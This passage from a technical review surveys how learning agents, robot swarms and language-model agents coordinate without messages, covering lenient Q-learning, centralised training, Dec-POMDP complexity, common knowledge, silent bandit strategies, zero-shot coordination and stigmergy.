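where the designer chooses θ. At θ = 1, this probability is 2 percent at first, 22 percent after the agent has chosen the action 500 times, and 95 percent after 1,000 times. The agent thus forgives its partner's early mistakes but later learns what each action really pays on average. It also explores less as the temperatures fall, and eventually stops.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on three versions of the climbing game, after tuning the method for each version. In the fully random version, every joint action has two equally likely payoffs that average to its payoff in the original game. The table shows how often the agents learned the best joint action.

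| Learning rule | Fixed rewards | One random reward | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Optimistic agents did much better in the middle column here than in Matignon and colleagues' tests, which suggests that results depend heavily on the settings. The lenient agents' success depended on tuning too. Wei and Luke set θ to ten million for fixed rewards, 1,000 for one random reward and 10 when all were random. A designer therefore has to know roughly how random the rewards are, or find out by trial and error. Lenient agents also do badly if their estimates start too high, because they don't lower them at first.

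Randomness in the state that follows an action causes similar trouble. An optimistic agent can treat a lucky transition as the normal result of its action. In a multi-step game with random transitions, lenient agents learned the best policy in 73 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for ordinary Q-learning, 27 percent for hysteretic learning and 23 percent for optimistic learning.

In larger teams, it is harder for an agent to tell whether its rewards vary by chance or because its partners are exploring. Matignon and colleagues tested this in another game with random rewards and heavy penalties for miscoordination. Ordinary Q-learning succeeded in every trial with two agents but in only 10 percent with five, while hysteretic learning fell from 99 to 56 percent. The best method with five agents succeeded in 94 percent of trials. It tracked how often each action brought its highest reward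 and weighted that reward by its frequency, but it works only in games with a single state.

Small changes in how quickly agents reduce their exploration can affect whether they find a best joint action. In a two-agent game with fixed rewards, ordinary learners found one in 97 percent of trials when they reduced the randomness of their choices by 0.3 percent per round. They succeeded in 73 percent of trials when the reduction was 0.2 percent per round, and in none when it was 10 percent.

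These methods don't need messages, a controller or access to other agents' data. They do need a way to measure the team's result and give every agent the same reward, and someone to tune the settings in repeated trials. The agents also need to learn in the same way. Wei and Luke cite earlier work in which lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium with one another but struggled when paired with agents using other algorithms.

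### How much centralised training helps

Centralised training has access to both agents' actions, so it can record that they receive a reward of 11 when both choose action a, and train each agent to do its part. The evidence is mixed on whether centralised training works better than training the agents separately.

The best-known surprise came from StarCraft II, a computer game in which researchers train teams of units to fight small battles. In 2020, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately, matched or beat leading centrally trained methods. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard learning method that keeps each change to a policy small. This may partly explain the result, because each agent has to adapt to teammates that change more slowly.

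*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) compares independent and centralized learning using tables of estimates instead of neural networks. Two predators chase two prey on a small grid, with different settings for speed and stamina. Each independent agent learns the values of its own five actions, while central learners share one table per team that covers all 25 joint actions.

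The central learners did worse in both roles. Independent learners did significantly better in 22 of 24 comparisons on a 5-by-5 grid and in all 24 on an 8-by-8 grid. Training five times longer on the smaller grid roughly doubled the gap, though this check used only three runs.

The way the central learners chose their actions may partly explain this. Each averaged the values in the joint table over all its partner's possible actions, the same calculation that makes action a look bad in the climbing game. Atif and Atif also tested pairs of predators in which each took its part of the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7.

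On the larger grid, the same change made predators 6 to 15 percent slower. The table had too many entries to fill in 200,000 episodes. Between 80 and 94 percent of the time, the predators had never tried the joint action that the table rated best for the state they were in. It was rated best only because estimates started at zero and most rewards were negative. Atif and Atif cite another recent comparison with a similar pattern, in which a central controller found better solutions when it had plenty of experience but lost this advantage in larger settings.

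They also found that a minor programming choice could decide the comparison. When several actions have equal estimates, the usual code for independent learners picks the first on the list, while their central learners picked at random. When predators and prey used the same method, breaking ties at random for both kinds of learner reversed which method captured prey faster in four of six settings on the larger grid. An experimenter who overlooked this could easily mistake the effect of tie-breaking for an effect of centralised training.

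An important limitation of the study as a test of cooperation is that a single predator can catch prey alone. The predators often arrived at a capture together, but pairs rarely caught more than one would expect from how each predator hunted with a random partner. Atif and Atif didn't run a task that required two predators for each capture, which would better test whether central learning helps when coordination is essential.

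### A claim of fundamental limits

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, that tasks requiring tight coordination need centralised training. Akella tested whether agents that learn separately do better if each also learns its own shaping reward. In the task, three agents have 25 steps to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each method was trained for 5,000 episodes, with three random seeds.

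| Training | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised PPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Independent PPO | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent PPO with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.89 |

Learned shaping brought no measurable benefit over plain independent learning. This is a useful negative result for one design, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected with three seeds. The comparison with centralised training is much harder to interpret, because no method covered even one landmark on average, and the method with the highest reward covered the fewest landmarks.

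Akella calls this a "coordination paradox" and suggests that the centrally trained agents learned to reduce their total distance from the landmarks instead of greedily covering them. But the environment's reward, as the paper defines it, only subtracts points, for the agents' distances from their nearest landmarks and for collisions, so even agents standing on one landmark each would score zero. A score of 1.92 is therefore possible only with the bonuses that Akella added for covering and approaching landmarks. The coverage bonus favours the independent agents, so the central method's lead must come from something else, possibly the bonus for approaching landmarks, whose size the paper doesn't give. Without scores that exclude the bonuses, we can't tell which team did the task better.

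Other details add to the doubt. The paper describes the main training settings as identical across methods, but its appendix lists a higher learning rate and more updates per batch for the centralised method. It reports an effect size of 2.84 for the gap between centralised training and learned shaping, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 42. It also describes the shaped agents' landmark coverage as 7.5 percent better than that of plain independent learners, when it was 7.5 percent worse.

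Akella argues that the learned shaping rewards failed because they lacked access to the other agents' positions, but the paper lists those positions among each agent's observations. In the theoretical part, Akella explains why separate learning can go wrong, including the moving-target problem, and sketches a proof that the best individual shaping need not lead to the team's best outcome. This doesn't mean separate learners can't reach that outcome. Lauer and Riedmiller's optimistic agents reach it without any central training in every fully cooperative game where nothing is random and each agent sees the full state.

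## What cannot be achieved without communication

Mathematicians have proved several limits on what separate agents can do, though Akella's experiment doesn't establish one. Most of these limits apply even when all the agents have the same reward, so better incentives can't remove them. But each limit depends on assumptions, and a designer can sometimes escape it by changing one.

### Telling identical agents apart

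Five identical robots face five doors, and each has to go through a different one. If they run the same program, the program makes no random choices, and every robot observes the same thing, all five choose the same door. As long as the environment responds to each robot in the same way, their observations stay identical, so their choices also match at every later step and they never take different roles.

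This argument holds for any reward the robots share. A designer could reward each robot for using a particular door, but that assigns the roles in advance. Messages alone don't help either, because identical robots would all send the same one at the same moment. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identical, deterministic processors connected in a ring can't elect a leader, even though they can exchange messages. The robots need something that differs between them, such as a serial number, a position or a private source of random numbers.

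If each robot picks a door at random, the probability that they pick five different ones is

5!/5⁵ = 120/3,125 ≈ 3.8%

No other rule that all five robots follow gives them a better chance of success in a single attempt. If every robot picks the doors with probabilities p₁ to p₅, they succeed with probability 5!·p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅, which is highest when the five probabilities are equal. Retrying helps, but how much depends on what the robots learn from a failure.

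| After a failed attempt | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| All five choose again | 26 |
| A robot that was alone at its door keeps it, and the others choose again among all five | 7.3 |
| A robot that was alone at its door keeps it, and the others choose again among the free doors | 3.5 |

Starting over each time is slow and requires a signal to every robot indicating whether all five succeeded. With ten robots and ten doors, it would take about 2,756 attempts on average. To decide whether to keep a door, a robot only has to notice whether another robot came to it. Wi-Fi devices use similar feedback when they wait a random time after a collision.

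### Planning for partial views

Agents with different roles still have trouble cooperating if each sees only part of the world. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a Markov game in which all agents get the same reward and each acts on its own observations. A designer can work out all the policies centrally beforehand.

A policy needs an action for every sequence of observations an agent might make, and the number of sequences grows quickly. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) count the possibilities for two agents with three actions and two possible observations each. After t observations, each agent may have seen any of 2^t sequences, so there are 3^(2·2^t) ways to assign an action to every sequence for both agents. That is 9 ways at the start, 81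 after one observation, 6,561 after two and 43 million after three.

If a single agent sees the whole state, a computer can find its best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that for two or more agents with partial views, the problem is NEXP-complete, a result that dates from 2000. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and solving them exactly probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is true even if the task has fewer steps than the world has states.

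The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to fill an n-by-n grid with square tiles so that all neighbouring tiles fit together. In the task, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square or tiles that don't fit for neighbouring squares. A further rule fixes the tile in the top left corner. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same complete tiling. A perfect policy therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The environment needs only 40 coin flips to pick two squares from a grid of more than a million, so a short task can encode a very large puzzle.

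If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that suit those squares. More generally, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) show in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that if messages are free, instant and error-free, a team loses nothing by sharing every observation, since an agent can always ignore what it is told. The team then has the same problem as a single agent with all the observations. In the table, the classes of problems from easiest to hardest are P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP.

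| What the agents observe | Without messages | With free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see the whole state | NEXP-complete for three or more agents | P-complete |
| Together they see part of the state | NEXP-complete for two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| They see nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows because the agents there have nothing to tell one another. A designer can therefore simplify the planning problem by giving every agent better sensors instead of a radio.

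These results concern the best possible policy in the worst case. Many real tasks are easier, and a designer may accept a policy that is less than optimal. But the results already allow agents to signal through their ordinary actions, so such signals don't remove the difficulty. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviews 29 papers and notes that these signals are often ambiguous, because an agent must tell a deliberate cue from a side effect of normal behaviour. Methods that rely on them often do worse than methods that use explicit messages.

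Al-Husseini and colleagues study teams that can communicate only some of the time, depending on where the agents are and what they do. Planning for such a team is still NEXP-complete, but the researchers solved small problems exactly. The table gives the highest average reward a team can achieve.

| Task | Steps | No communication | Some communication | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evacuation at sea | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
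| Medical evacuation at sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Pushing boxes | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Listening for a tiger behind one of two doors | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |

Without communication, agents lose almost none of the reward in the firefighting task but three-quarters of it in the tiger task. In the evacuation task, where aircraft and boats bring patients to hospitals, adding one step raises the loss from negligible to half the reward. The benefit of communication also depends on where it is allowed. In a six-step Mars rover task, letting the rovers communicate at the drilling sites brought nearly the full benefit, while letting them communicate at the survey sites brought none.

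### When agents must be certain of each other

Some tasks require agents to act at the same moment or not at all. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

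Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that two generals who must attack together, but whose messengers may not arrive, never attack, even if every messenger gets through. Suppose some procedure worked, and consider one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if it didn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure needed the fewest messages. A procedure with no messages can't work either, because the second general would never hear of the attack.

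The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level to this chain. Halpern and Moses prove that, when messages can get lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so without any messages.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals are a team with identical utilities, and that their opponent is the environment that controls the messages. A larger reward for victory doesn't help as long as they insist on certainty, but rewards can affect how much certainty agents need. In the stag hunt from the first section, an agent hunts stag if it is at least 75 percent confident that its partner will too. If nine in ten messengers get through, a general with those payoffs can send one and attack, and the other can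 attack on receiving the message. Sending five messengers would reduce the risk of attacking alone to one in 100,000, if captures are independent.

A shared clock can create common knowledge, which unreliable messages can't. If the generals agree, before they part, to attack at five o'clock, at five it is common knowledge that the time has come. Real clocks differ slightly, so the attacks will only be nearly simultaneous, which is usually enough. However, a clock can't help the generals respond together to something only one of them has seen.

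A public announcement can let agents work out something they otherwise never could, even if it states a fact they all already know. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who have been playing in the mud. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father says that at least one forehead is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that their own is. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only muddy ones. Every child can already see a muddy forehead, so the father has told nobody a new fact about the mud. Yet Alice and Bob will both answer yes the second time he asks. If Alice were clean, Bob would have seen no mud on anyone else and answered yes the first time. He didn't, so Alice knows she is muddy, and Bob reasons the same way. Without the announcement, Bob would have had no reason to answer yes even if Alice had been clean, so Alice could have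 learned nothing from his answer, and the children would never work it out however often their father asked.

### Learning when payoffs are private

Unlike the generals, agents with different owners often don't know each other's goals. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied what such agents can learn. They call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent adjusts its behaviour using its own payoffs and what everyone does, but not the others' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is smooth, makes no random choices and depends only on current behaviour.

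A game with three agents shows why. Each agent chooses between two actions. Agent 1 wants to match agent 2's action, agent 2 wants to match agent 3's, and agent 3 wants to differ from agent 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose each action with probability one half. For each agent i, let dᵢ be its current probability of choosing the first action minus one half.

When d₂ is zero, both actions give agent 1 the same payoff. For all it knows, the other two may have payoffs that make everyone's current behaviour an equilibrium, and then agent 1 would have to stay where it is. It can't tell that case from the real one, so it has to stay put in both. Near the equilibrium, its rate of change can therefore depend only on d₂, and the same reasoning applies around the ring:

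d₁′ = c₁d₂, d₂′ = c₂d₃, d₃′ = c₃d₁

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the learning rule. The differences change over time like e^(λt), where λ³ = c₁c₂c₃. The three solutions for λ, some of them complex, add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, a borderline case Hart and Mas-Colell exclude, at least one has a positive real part and small deviations grow. If each of the three agents simply moves towards its better action, with c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = −1, they spiral away from the equilibrium.

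Agents can get around this result by experimenting at random, as turbines do under payoff-based rules, but the search can be slow. Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that when each agent starts out knowing only its own payoffs, the amount of information the agents must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with their number, whether they exchange it through messages or through their actions.

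Unlike the other limits, this one can disappear if a single designer sets all the rewards. The designer can choose a potential game, in which agents that take turns improving their own payoffs always reach an equilibrium. The limit matters most when the agents have different owners who keep their goals private.

### Learning in silence with an agreed plan

If agents can agree on a strategy before they start, they can learn together well without messages. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly picks one of several arms without knowing how often each pays out. In the cooperative version, several players pick at once and try to use the best arms without choosing the same one. Their regret is how much less they earn than if they had used the best arms from the start.

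Bubeck and Budzinski (2020) solved this problem for two players, Alice and Bob, with three arms in *Coordination without communication*. Each player sees only its own result, so after a bad round it can't tell whether it collided with the other player or was unlucky. If the players try to share whichever two arms seem best, they may disagree near a tie about which two those are, because their estimates differ slightly. Suppose Alice plays arm 1 and Bob plays arm 2, written (1, 2), when those two arms seem best.

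- If arms 1 and 3 seem best, they must play (1, 3). With (3, 1), both would play arm 1 if Alice thought arms 1 and 2 were best and Bob thought arms 1 and 3 were.
- If arms 2 and 3 seem best, (2, 3) can clash with (1, 2) on arm 2, and (3, 2) can clash with (1, 3) on arm 3.

No assignment of arms is safe for all possible estimates, so the players divide the space of estimates into regions. They put a thin strip between regions that would clash, and inside it they play a worse pair of arms that is compatible with both sides. They position the strips at random so that the true payout rates are unlikely to fall inside one, and they use the same random numbers so that both have the same map.

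Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended this to any number of players m and arms K, as long as there are enough arms. Over T rounds, the expected regret is at most of the order of

m·K^(11/2)·√(T log T)

and with probability at least 1 − 1/T the players never collide at all. Even a single player can't generally do better than the order of √T, so silence costs at most a factor of √(log T) in the long run. Bubeck and Budzinski argue that this factor is probably unavoidable, based on a proof for a related problem. When T rises from 10,000 to one million, the bound on the average loss per round falls to about an eighth. However, K^(11/2) is already about 316,000 for ten arms, so the guarantee means little until the players have played for a very long time.

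The players need no messages or controller during the game, but they must agree beforehand on who plays which part. They also need a public source of random numbers, for which Bubeck and colleagues suggest unpredictable weather. Players that can detect collisions can do without shared random numbers. *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a two-player strategy that achieves regret of the order of √T without them, even when payouts don't follow fixed probabilities. The proof starts with players that send messages, then replaces the messages with information from collisions. For example, a player can collide on purpose to signal a one and stay away to signal a zero.

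### Conventions among strangers

Agents that have never met have no agreed plan, so they must find a convention that the others are likely to find too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, knowing that they would win only if their partner gave the same answer. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Two randomly chosen participants would match about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins. Schelling called such a prominent choice a focal point.

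The rewards did not favor heads over tails, so people relied on the names and on a shared habit of saying "heads" first. Programs can have focal points too, such as the first action on a list, but only if their builders list the actions in the same order.

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, works better for competition than for cooperation. Hammond and colleagues explain that in a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A chess program can therefore prepare for unfamiliar opponents by playing itself. A cooperative task can have many equilibria that are equally good but incompatible, and self-play settles on one of them largely by chance.

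In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues proposed the problem of ad hoc teamwork: building an agent that works well with teammates it has never met. Such an agent has to work out how its teammates behave and adapt to them. In the two-door game from the first section, it could go left, see its partner go right and then switch. But if both agents are equally adaptable, both switch, and they fail again. They can avoid repeating this indefinitely if each switches with probability one half, which gives them an even chance of matching in each later round.

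Zero-shot coordination requires agents to succeed the first time they meet. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the other is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine. If two of them trained separately, they match only one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would do much better with the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

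Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds this lever. During training, it randomly relabels the parts of the game that are interchangeable, differently for each partner, so an agent can't rely on an arbitrary label. Formally, it chooses the policy π that maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the pair's reward and φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. Pulling one of the nine equal levers now scores 1/9 even in training, while pulling the odd one scores 0.9. The designer has to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and the other agents' designers must use the same method.

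Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. Agents trained by self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but less than 3 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 15, and to about 22 when the agents also learned to predict facts about their own cards.

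In 2021, Hu and others introduced off-belief learning, which trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed, simple policy had chosen them. This prevents agents from inventing private codes, and agents trained this way scored almost 24 with partners from other runs. The same year, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed that Other-Play can itself have several equally good solutions that don't work together, so designers may still need to agree on how to break ties. All these methods reduce what agents must agree on, but their designers still have to choose the same method.

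The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, described in the first section, shows what can happen when designers haven't coordinated. Models trained on different countries' rules failed more often than two drivers choosing sides by coin toss, who would fail in about half of the scenes. Models without this training rarely failed, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with the same habits. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from a common base model may be better able to reason about one another. Such systems could share conventions that nobody deliberately gave them, but further training for different markets can remove those conventions.

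## Robots and swarms that coordinate through what they see and leave behind

Agents that share habits can coordinate without messages. Robots can also coordinate through what they see, because one robot's work often changes what the next one sees. In 1992 the roboticist Ronald Arkin published *Cooperation without Communication*, a study of simulated robots that collected objects without exchanging messages. Each robot reacted only to what it sensed, moving toward objects and away from obstacles and other robots. Two robots that noticed the same object both headed for it and could carry it faster together, although neither had asked for help.

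### When the work itself is visible

In *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems*, Balch and Arkin (1994) tested how much messages help small teams of robots. They ran thousands of simulations on three tasks, then put the same control system on real robots.

- In foraging, robots look for objects and carry them to a home base. Several robots can move a heavy object faster than one, up to the top speed of a single robot.
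- In consuming, they work on each object where it lies. An object that keeps one robot busy for 12 minutes keeps three busy for four.
- In grazing, they have to cover an area, as in mowing a lawn.

The robots either sent nothing, signalled what they were doing, or broadcast the location of an object they had found. Communication improved some tasks significantly, but grazing robots gained almost nothing from it because they could already see on the ground where others had been. A foraging robot that finds a cluster of objects leaves no such sign for robots out of view. Where communication helped, signalling what a robot was doing worked almost as well as broadcasting a location.

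A visible trace can save robots many wasted visits, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose they must mow 95 of a field's 100 squares. They need about 300 visits in total if they pick squares at random and can't tell cut grass from uncut, but only 95 if they can see which squares are cut. A radio could still shorten their journeys to distant uncut squares, but it couldn't reduce the number of visits further.

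Other studies of foraging disagree about the value of signals. Balch and Arkin cite a team of small robots that got about 50 percent better at reaching targets when a robot could summon others with a lamp or an infrared signal. Arkin, Balch and Nitz reported in 1993 that a simple signal could improve foraging significantly, and that adding robots made foraging faster with or without the signal. But in *The Limited Utility of Communication in Simple Organisms*, Scheutz and Schermerhorn found that communication had only limited benefits for simulated simple foragers and did harm in some environments. Crowding may be part of the reason. Maja Matarić found that a team collecting objects did worse as it grew, and a signal that draws every robot to the same spot could increase the crowding.

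### Rewards for progress and rewards for delivery

The robots in Arkin's studies followed rules that people had written. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain* (1997), Matarić had four real robots learn when to use each of several ready-made behaviours while they collected pucks. Each robot tracked four yes-or-no conditions: whether it held a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether it was "night", when robots were supposed to rest. These gave 16 possible situations. In each, the robot chose among wandering, spreading out, heading home and resting, so it had 64 values to learn.

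Rewards for delivering a puck came too rarely to teach a robot much in a short trial. Matarić added rewards for intermediate events, such as picking up a puck, and penalties for mistakes, such as dropping one in the wrong place. She also added two measures of progress. A robot carrying a puck earned reward as it approached home and lost reward as it moved away, and a robot near another earned reward for moving away from it. Robots with the progress measures learned more of the correct policy than robots with the event rewards alone, and robots rewarded only for deliveries learned the least.

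Progress rewards carry the same risk as other shaping rewards, and they also require a way to measure progress. Matarić's robots used fixed beacons in the laboratory to work out their position and thus their distance from home. They did not need information about the other robots' rewards.

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), Tucker Balch compared three ways of rewarding robots as they learned to sort objects of two colours into two places. In one group, each robot was rewarded only for its own deliveries (a local reward). In another, all the robots were rewarded whenever any of them made a delivery (a global reward). A third group earned shaped rewards, much like Matarić's.

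To measure specialisation, Balch grouped robots that behaved alike and computed the team's "social entropy":

H = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of robots in group k. A team of four identical robots scores 0, two pairs score 1, and four robots that all behave differently score 2. Local and shaped rewards gave the best results and the least specialisation. Robots with the global reward became more varied and collected less. In Balch's simulated robot football, a global reward also produced specialists, but there the specialists made the better team.

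The difference probably depends on how the robots' contributions combine. In foraging, the team's result is roughly the sum of individual deliveries, so a robot's own deliveries are close to its difference reward, and the global reward only adds noise from its teammates. In football, a player that stays back to defend may never score, and rewarding it for its own goals would teach it to leave its position. Differences in behaviour among robots can therefore reflect a useful division of labour or poor learning by some of them.

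### Deposit, decay and response

The mown lawn is a simple case of stigmergy, or coordination through traces. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest without a plan or a leader. One termite's pellet of mud prompts another termite to add to it, and the growing heap prompts more termites to do the same.

Ant trails have become the standard model for engineers. An ant deposits a chemical called pheromone as it walks, the pheromone evaporates, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. If τ_i is the amount on path i, each round changes it to

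τ_i ← (1 − ρ)·τ_i + Δ_i

where ρ is the share that evaporates and Δ_i is what the ants have just deposited. In the simplest version, an ant picks path i with probability

P(i) = τ_i / Σ_j τ_j

Suppose ten ants per round choose between two paths to food, one twice as long as the other. An ant leaves 1 unit on the short path or half a unit on the long one, half of all pheromone evaporates each round, and both paths start with 10 units. On average, the trails develop like this:

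| Round | Trail on short path | Trail on long path | Ants choosing the short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 57% |
| 3 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 71% |

The short path gains more pheromone per ant, and each small lead in pheromone attracts more ants, so the ants come to favor the short path without any one of them having compared the two.

Evaporation lets the colony abandon a path that stops working. Once all ten ants use the short path, its trail settles at 20 units. If a stone then blocks the path and half the pheromone evaporates each round, the trail falls below 1 unit after five rounds. At an evaporation rate of 1 percent, a trail of the same strength would take about 300 rounds to fade that far, and ants would keep walking into the stone. But fast evaporation can also erase a useful trail that few ants use. If half evaporates each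 round and an ant passes only once in ten rounds, about a thousandth of its deposit is left when the next one arrives. A designer has to match the rate to the traffic and to how quickly the environment changes.

*LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) uses language models to choose paths, update the pheromone and apply evaporation, with a separate prompt for each task. The prompt for choosing a path also includes the current step number and an instruction to explore early and follow the better trail later. Part of the coordination therefore comes from a schedule the programmer wrote, so success doesn't show that the trail alone coordinated the agents.

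Agents can also coordinate by reshaping their surroundings, without using a special substance. *Emergence of Stigmergic Transport in Granular Environments* (2026) describes agents that create paths as they move through loose material. These paths then guide their later movement. In *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026), simulated agents respond to local signs of water flow and alter the ground, which changes the flow they encounter next. This process forms a network of canals without any agent having a map of one.

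### From simulated trails to real robots

Construction robots can use the building as the trace. In 2014 Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal presented TERMES, a team of small robots that climb over a structure and add bricks to it. The robots built user-specified designs without sending one another messages. Before they started, a program turned the design into one-way routes and rules for when a robot could add a brick at each spot. A robot then needed only to sense the heights of the bricks around it. If one robot broke down or arrived late, the others could carry on, since the structure recorded what remained to be done. Building without messages thus depended on central planning beforehand, which the canal model does not need.

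Pheromone trails are harder to build into robots. Some laboratories project trails onto the floor from above, but this requires a central computer to track every robot and draw its trail. Designers can also have some robots stand still as beacons that store trail values and transmit them to nearby robots, but then the swarm depends on messages again. *A Stigmergy-Based Design for a Minimalistic Foraging Robotic Swarm* describes a decentralised design for robots that can't measure their positions and have no outside infrastructure, but says that stigmergy remains difficult to build into robots for real applications.

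In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) used small robots that shine ultraviolet light on a coated floor. The coating changes colour under the light and slowly fades back, so trails form and disappear without a computer. People had designed all earlier trail behaviours for robot swarms by hand, but Salman and colleagues used a program called Habanero to design them. The designer specifies how to score the whole swarm's performance, and Habanero searches in simulation for a combination of ready-made behaviours and switching rules that scores well. Each robot then runs that combination on its own.

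Salman and colleagues report that these designs were as good as those made by people, and in some cases better. The robots used their trails to organise themselves in space, to remember and to communicate. Nobody had told them what a mark should mean, but they all had the same program, so a mark meant the same thing to each of them. According to *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours*, a summary from IRIDIA, the team's laboratory in Brussels, current technology for robot pheromones still has limitations that further research must overcome. A warehouse, for example, would need a floor that its robots could mark.

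Robots also tend to do worse in reality than in simulation. In 2014, members of the same laboratory compared two ways to design swarm behaviour automatically. One evolved a neural network that controlled each robot directly, and the other assembled ready-made behaviours. The neural networks did better in simulation, but the assembled behaviours did better on real robots. A flexible controller can rely on details of the simulator that don't exist in the world, which is partly why Habanero uses only ready-made parts.

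In *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies*, Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026) trained a drone and a wheeled rover so that the drone could land on the rover while the rover was moving. The training was centralised, but afterwards each robot chose its actions with its own policy.

Llanes and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. In one, a neural network issued commands directly. In the other, the network only set the priorities of a planner that uses a model of the robots' physics. The planner computes a short series of feasible movements, carries out the first and then plans again. On real hardware, the robots with planners landed successfully every time, while those with only networks did so 60 percent of the time. The robots shared a goal in both cases, so conflicting incentives didn't cause the failures. The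 result suggests that building physics into the policy can help a team more than changing its reward again, at least when timing is this tight.

Llanes and colleagues also trained two simulated robots to evade two pursuers. The pursuers followed a fixed steering rule, and the evaders learned to lure them into colliding with each other. The evaders coordinated partly through the pursuers, whose movements depended on what both evaders did.

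### Language models that inherit designs

A trail carries one number per place. A machine or a program that an agent leaves behind can carry far more. In *SwarmWorld* (2026), Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed 200 language-model agents on a simulated map of 72 by 54 squares. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the agents had to find materials such as chitin and seaweed, build devices and write programs to control them, so that their environment could better withstand drought, pollution and storms. Nobody assigned them roles. The researchers compared four conditions:

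| Condition | Messages, notes, teaching and trade | Copying others' programs | Noticing others' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated agents | No | No | No |

In the third condition, the agents couldn't inherit skills, and they couldn't see who had made a device or which version it came from. They could notice only physical changes, such as a shrinking resource or a new machine. The fourth condition put 100 agents in 100 separate worlds and took the best result on each measure.

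Soha describes how a design could spread without messages. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another found it, copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed the modified program in its own device to compare the two. The agents also divided up the work, with some roaming and experimenting while others stayed near the machines to build and maintain them. Individual agents changed roles over time.

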